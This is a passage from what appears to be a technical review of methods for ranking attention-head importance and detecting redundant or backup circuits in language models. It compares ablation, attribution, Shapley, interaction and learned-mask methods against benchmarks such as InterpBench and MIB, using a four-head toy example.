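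The trees find an interaction most easily when smaller groups of the same units also matter. Butler and colleagues found this pattern in models' responses to missing words and image patches, but those tests didn't cover heads. Interchangeable heads should fit the pattern well. If any one of m heads can do a job worth 10 points, every group of them has a coefficient of size 10/2ᵐ. But the coefficients shrink quickly as m grows, from 2.5 for two heads to about 0.6 for four. An XOR arrangement, in which only the largest group has a nonzero coefficient, would be harder to detect.

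An earlier method, *SPEX* (2025), estimates the same kind of coefficients with a sparse Fourier transform. It needs about 20,000 runs for interactions among up to five of 100 units. Butler and colleagues report equal accuracy with about a tenth as many. *SPEX* avoids calculating the interaction terms I(T) directly because doing so can amplify noise. For a group of four heads, I(T) combines 16 measurements, so if their errors are independent and equally large, its error is four times that of a single measurement.

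Butler and colleagues tested their method on heads in Llama 3.1 8B, using multiple-choice questions about US history. They examined three layers, or 96 heads, at a time and pruned the heads that were least important according to the fitted coefficients. In early, middle and late layers, the pruned models were more accurate than those pruned using a Lasso regression that ignores interactions or the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in performance in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. This variation reflects both heads that substitute for each other and heads that depend on each other, so it doesn't measure redundancy by itself.

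Bair and colleagues cite 5,000 evaluations per group, so covering all 32 layers in 11 groups would take 55,000 evaluations and would still miss interactions between groups. Conditional co-ablation would take about 2,000 evaluations on the same model, but only for one primary set.

Bouchaffra's analysis of head synergy takes much less computation because it doesn't remove anything. It uses the tokens that heads attend to most on 500 maths problems to estimate how much information heads in the same layer share. Every triple of heads measured in BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama had a negative interaction, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy.

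With a sample of only 500 problems, heads could appear to share information without being redundant. If a head's sequence of most-attended tokens is different for each problem, its estimated entropy is ln 500, or 6.215. The joint entropy of two such heads is also 6.215, so their estimated shared information is 6.215 + 6.215 − 6.215 = 6.215, even if they do unrelated things. Bouchaffra reports this value for almost every pair in BERT's first layer. The same ceiling would make the interactions among triples negative under the paper's sign convention. Even a reliable estimate of shared information wouldn't show that one head could replace another, because showing that requires an ablation.

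### A search that found no backup circuit

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for a backup by removing a circuit and running the search again. They studied how models choose between animate and inanimate nouns. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a noun such as "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by one such as "storm". The metric was the average logit of several hundred animate nouns minus that of several hundred inanimate ones.

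They used EAP-IG to rank the connections between components in four models. For each model, the circuit was the smallest set of top-ranked connections that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. This share is the circuit's faithfulness. They then removed either the whole circuit or only its 20 highest-ranked connections, and repeated the search on what remained:

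| Model | Faithfulness left after removing the top 20 | Best new circuit after removing the top 20 | Best new circuit after removing the whole circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.0004 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.00003 |

Removing 20 connections nearly eliminated the behaviour, so little remained for a backup circuit to explain. In the name circuit, by contrast, GPT-2 small kept most of its logit difference without the three name movers. The damage also depended on which connections were removed. When Punzo and colleagues removed any of the other sets of 20 they tried, faithfulness was still at least 0.58.

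The results are good evidence against a compact second route that works independently of the first, but they don't rule out local backups that share the circuit's earlier steps. The connection from the embeddings to the first MLP was among the most important in the animacy circuits, and a backup that relied on it would fail along with the original. Removing the whole name circuit from GPT-2 small would probably disable the backup name movers too, because it would remove the earlier heads that help them choose the right name.

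The replacement values could also hide backups. Punzo and colleagues gave the removed connections values from the contrasting sentence instead of setting them to zero. Later units therefore received evidence for the wrong kind of noun, and a head that responds only to a missing signal might have stayed inactive. They acknowledge that a different objective or dataset, or a search for a much larger set of connections, might reveal distributed redundancy.

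The experiment also provides less evidence about attention heads than about MLPs, which dominated the circuits in all four models. Heads had a much smaller share of the importance, and the earlier pruning results suggest that models can compensate for lost attention layers more easily than for lost MLPs.

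## How can an importance ranking be tested?

Nobody knows the true importance of the heads in a trained model, so researchers judge a ranking by what it predicts. In most tests, they remove units in ranked order and measure how performance falls. In others, they use models with planted circuits, or check whether a result holds on new prompts or in a new training run.

### Deletion curves

Researchers draw two deletion curves, which plot the model's performance as they remove units in ranked order. A good ranking gives a small area under the curve when they remove the most important units first, and a large area when they remove the least important first. They compare both curves with a baseline that removes units in random order.

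The two directions favour different rankings. In the four-head model, every curve starts at 14 points and ends at 0, so the sum of the three scores in between is enough to compare areas:

| Ranking, most important first | Scores when removing from the top | Sum (low is good) | Scores when removing from the bottom | Sum (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value: A, B, C, D | 14, 4, 0 | 18 | 14, 10, 10 | 34 |
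| Greedy removal: B, C, D, A | 14, 10, 10 | 34 | 14, 14, 10 | 38 |
| Single removal: C, then A, B and D in random order | 10, 10, 6.7 | 26.7 | 14, 10.7, 4 | 28.7 |
| Random order | 13, 10.3, 6 | 29.3 | 13, 10.3, 6 | 29.3 |
| A, D, C, B | 14, 14, 10 | 38 | 14, 10, 10 | 34 |

The Shapley ranking has the best possible sum from the top, and greedy removal has the best possible sum from the bottom. No ranking can achieve both, because the first requires A and B to be next to each other and the second requires C to come between them. Single removal does slightly worse than chance from the bottom because it discards both A and B before C.

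The ranking in the last row puts A first and B last. When heads are removed from the top, performance doesn't change until the third removal, and the 10 points that A and B supply are lost only with the final one. This ranking is the worst of the 24 possible orders on that test. When heads are removed from the bottom, it ties with the Shapley ranking, even though it places the useless head second.

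Cumulative removal also favours rankings built by joint removal, such as those from CRIS. That is fair if the ranking will be used for pruning, but less fair to a ranking that describes the intact model. Suppose B is a dormant backup and the other heads write directly to the output. Ranking by direct effect then puts A first, C second, and B and D tied for third. This ranking correctly describes what each head contributes, but its average sum from the top is 29, almost the same as for a random order.

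### Pruning at random

Random pruning has sometimes been hard to beat. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, found that they could prune a large fraction of heads at random from a translation-style Transformer and BERT with limited effect on accuracy. In the Transformer, pruning heads in locations that earlier studies had linked to importance did no more harm than pruning others. In BERT, pruning the lower layers gave similar results to pruning the upper layers, although the lower layers had been considered more important. Sparing the middle layers and not pruning consecutive layers did help.

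This is weaker evidence against head rankings than it may seem, partly because a head's location is a much coarser guide than its individual score. Budhraja and colleagues also fine-tuned their models, and the remaining heads compensated to a roughly equal degree, so retraining may have hidden differences between good and bad choices of heads. When Bair and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B without retraining it, their five top-ranked heads were far more important for maths than five random ones.

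### Models with planted circuits

A more direct test uses a model whose circuit is already known. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, created 86 small transformers for this purpose. For 85 of them, they started with short programs and used a tool called Tracr to compile each program into a transformer. Compiled transformers have unnatural weights, most of them zero, so the researchers trained new ones to carry out the same programs. They trained each model to meet three requirements:

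1. It gives the right answer on ordinary inputs.
2. If a head in the circuit receives its value from another input, the answer changes exactly as it would in the program.
3. If a head outside the circuit receives its value from another input, the answer stays the same.

Gupta and colleagues tested five search methods on the 16 main models. ACDC, a greedy search over connections, was the most accurate, though EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it. Plain EAP did poorly. They also found that these models had very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until the models met the second and third requirements perfectly.

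The training also removes most of the redundancy that a ranking method would need to handle. A dormant backup would violate the second requirement, because it would keep the answer from changing when the main head received a different value. It could still satisfy the third, because changing the backup does nothing while the main head works.

Some redundancy could remain if the program calculates something twice, or if several heads share one step. The benchmark's model of the name task allows such sharing because it assigns each step to a whole layer of four heads. But its planted circuit keeps only the three main steps of GPT-2 small's name circuit and leaves out the backup name movers, so a high score on *InterpBench* is little evidence that a method can find backups.

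### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, applies a similar test to ordinary language models. Its circuit track uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are the name prompts, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and school science questions from the ARC dataset.

Each method ranks a model's connections or components. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to 100%, and gives the rest their values from a contrasting prompt. At each size it calculates

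faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(∅)] / [m(model) − m(∅)],

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best.

*MIB* also includes a model with a planted circuit for the name task. There, the score is the AUROC for ranking the circuit's connections above the others. The table shows this score and some of the CMD results:

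| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Llama, names | Llama, easy science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
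| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |

Exact patching measures each connection's separate effect correctly, yet its AUROC on the planted circuit was 0.28, worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. *MIB* suggests that it may have been run on too few examples because it is slow, and that separate effects may be poor predictors of joint ones. Too few examples should push the AUROC towards 0.5, though, not far below it. One possible explanation is that the ranking used signed scores, which would put connections with large negative effects at the bottom.

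Rankings of whole components are also at a disadvantage against rankings of individual connections. Keeping a component counts as keeping all its outgoing connections, so a component ranking reaches the size limit much faster. Its poor scores therefore don't necessarily mean that it orders heads badly.

The faithfulness curve keeps units from the top of the ranking, so it is closely related to the deletion curve that removes the least important units first. In the four-head model, the rankings A, C, B, D and A, C, D, B would get the same perfect result, because adding B or D makes no difference once A and C are present. The test therefore can't show whether a method has detected that B is a substitute.

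### Newer benchmark results

In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report a competition in which three teams tested eight methods for finding circuits on the benchmark's hidden test sets. An entry that averages four methods' scores had the best CPR on GPT-2's name prompts, 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Another entry discarded connections whose effects changed sign between samples. It had a CMD of 0.01 on Qwen's name prompts, but 0.45 on Llama's multiple-choice questions, where plain EAP had 0.09. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the metric.

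A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits' logit difference averaged 2.43 times the full model's. Leaving out heads that lower the logit difference, such as negative name mover 10.7, can produce such a result. The averaging method also had a CMD of 0.03 on the same prompts. One curve can't produce both figures, because a curve with an average height of 2.43 must be at least 1.43 away from 1 on average. The two scores must come from different circuits, so a method's name alone doesn't identify the ranking that produced a score.

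Later methods have made modest gains. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used RelP instead of ordinary gradients on Llama 3.1 and reported the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reported scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG. On the name prompts, several methods already have a CMD of 0.03 or less, so it is hard to distinguish them by this score.

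### Tests that include removal

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, add a measure called kill, which is the damage from removing the circuit divided by the damage from removing all candidate units. In the four-head model, {A, C} and {B, C} are perfectly faithful, but each has a kill of only 4/14 because removing it leaves the other substitute in place. {A, B, C} has a kill of 1. Testing both faithfulness and kill shows when a circuit works by itself but leaves out its backups.

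A second measure, net, subtracts the average damage to other tasks, which identifies circuits that score well by disabling the whole model. A third gives more weight to small circuits, because an ordinary area counts sizes from 1% to 2% as much as sizes from 50% to 51%, where nearly every ranking has already recovered the behaviour.

The name circuit in GPT-2 small is a rare test case because its backups are documented. When units were scored by removal alone, the backup name movers scored 0.74 and the main name movers 0.14. Vaidyanathan and colleagues then sometimes held later units at their original values during a removal, so that those units couldn't compensate, and averaged over many choices of which units to remove and which to hold. With this method, the main name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

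Holding a unit fixed helps only if it was inactive. If B is inactive, holding it in that state means that removing A causes a 10-point drop. If A and B are both active, removing A while B is held fixed leaves the output unchanged, and only removing both shows what they do. The researchers' ranking method, JuntaLearner, therefore also removes sets of units. It starts with large sets and gradually shrinks them, learning which removals do the most damage. In the four-head model, removing A and B does more damage than removing any other pair, even though C is the most damaging head to remove alone.

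In tests on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner beat EAP-IG on kill and net and did at least as well as exact patching of single heads. Its training goal is close to the definition of kill, so kill isn't a neutral measure of its performance. A better-controlled comparison is with the same method trained only on single heads. Training on shrinking sets of heads gave better results on every measure in all three models, which is good evidence that joint removal itself improves the ranking.

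Even a broad set of tests may not settle whether a ranking is right, because the results can disagree. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, therefore separately reports recovery of the behaviour, overlap between circuits, ablation results and performance in applications.

### Stability across training runs

A ranking may describe one trained model accurately but not another with the same architecture. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared 26 configurations of small GPT-like models. They trained each 2-, 4- and 8-layer configuration 50 times from different random starting weights, and each 12-layer configuration 5 times.

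Each head was compared with the heads in the same layer of every other copy of the model, and the highest similarity in attention weights was recorded for each copy. The head's stability is the average of these highest similarities. In one eight-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Because only the best match counts, even 0.70 overstates how similar a typical pair of heads would be.

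Middle-layer heads were also the least similar to others in their own layer. This may help explain why Budhraja and colleagues got better results when they spared the middle layers, although heads with different attention weights can still perform the same function.

Bali and colleagues also removed individual heads and measured the rise in perplexity. Within each layer, the correlation between stability and importance was small and noisy, but tended to become more negative with depth. They conclude that unstable heads matter more in deeper layers. Because they removed one head at a time, this comparison could miss redundant heads.

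Stability also depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights in training. AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient update, produced more stable heads than Adam in the deeper models, with almost no change in perplexity. The residual stream was more stable than the heads under either optimiser. Different heads can thus produce similar combined results, and a list of important heads from one training run may not apply to the next.

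### Stability across inputs and levels of detail

Results can also vary within one trained model. Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for copying repeated sequences, and the circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger. But the connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters, so the larger circuits may not mean that the models handle rare tokens differently. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

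The circuit tests were checked for their ability to detect a real difference, using small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in all six. This check makes the negative result for rare and common tokens more convincing, though it doesn't cover differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

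One evaluation kept only the connections that the search had selected. Another kept every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection, which raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A list of heads may therefore seem to explain a behaviour even when much of the performance comes from connections the search rejected.

Makou and colleagues recommend repeating a search and keeping the connections selected in most runs. This finds stable structure, but it can discard components that substitute for one another. Suppose any one of three heads can do a job, and each of three searches selects one at random. With probability 2/9, every search selects a different head, so a majority vote keeps none of them and the resulting circuit can't do the job.

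### The measures compared

The table applies the main measures to the four-head model. The last column gives the largest model in the studies discussed above.

| Measure | Question it answers | Scores for A, B, C, D | Cost | Known failure | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | What is lost if only this unit goes? | 0, 0, 4, 0 | One run per unit | Misses units with substitutes | Pythia, 12B |
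| Restoring one unit | What can this unit do without the others? | 10, 10, 4, 0 | One run per unit | Misses units that need each other | Llama 3.1, 8B, for groups of connections |
| Direct effect | What does this unit write to the output? | 10, 0, 4, 0 if B is dormant and the others write directly | One forward pass | Misses work done through later units | Chinchilla and Llama, 7B |
| Attribution patching | What would a small change do, scaled up? | 0, 0, 4, 0 | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Saturation, cancellation and redundancy | Pythia, 12B |
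| Second-order correction | What would patching this unit alone do? | 0, 0, 4, 0 | About three times attribution patching | Ignores interactions between units; one step can overshoot | Gemma 2, 9B |
| Integrated gradients, all gates together | How much does each unit add as all of them open? | 5, 5, 4, 0 | Several gradient passes, often 5 to 20 | Depends on the path; confuses OR with AND | Llama 3.1, 8B |
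| Random removal at rate p | What does this unit add when others are often missing? | 10p, 10p, 4, 0 | 100 to 8,000 runs | The order depends on p | Llama 3.1, 8B, with p at most 5% |
| Shapley value | What is this unit's fair share? | 5, 5, 4, 0 | Often over 1,000 samples per unit | Large groups of substitutes get small shares | XLM-R Base, 144 heads |
| Learned gates | Which small set is enough? | Keeps C and either A or B | One training run, repeated to find alternatives | Chooses arbitrarily between substitutes | Llama 3, 8B |
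| Conditional co-ablation, with A as the primary set | What becomes important once A is gone? | B 10, C 0, D 0 | 2n + 1 runs for n candidates | Needs the right primary set | Llama 3.1, 8B |
| ProxySPEX | Which units and groups best predict performance? | Sizes 2.5, 2.5, 2, 0, plus 2.5 for A and B together | About 5,000 runs per 96 heads | Large groups of substitutes leave faint signals | Llama 3.1, 8B |
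| JuntaLearner | Which sets do the most damage? | C as a single head, A and B as a pair | One training run; cost doesn't grow with the number of units | Its training goal resembles one of its tests | Llama 3.1, 8B |
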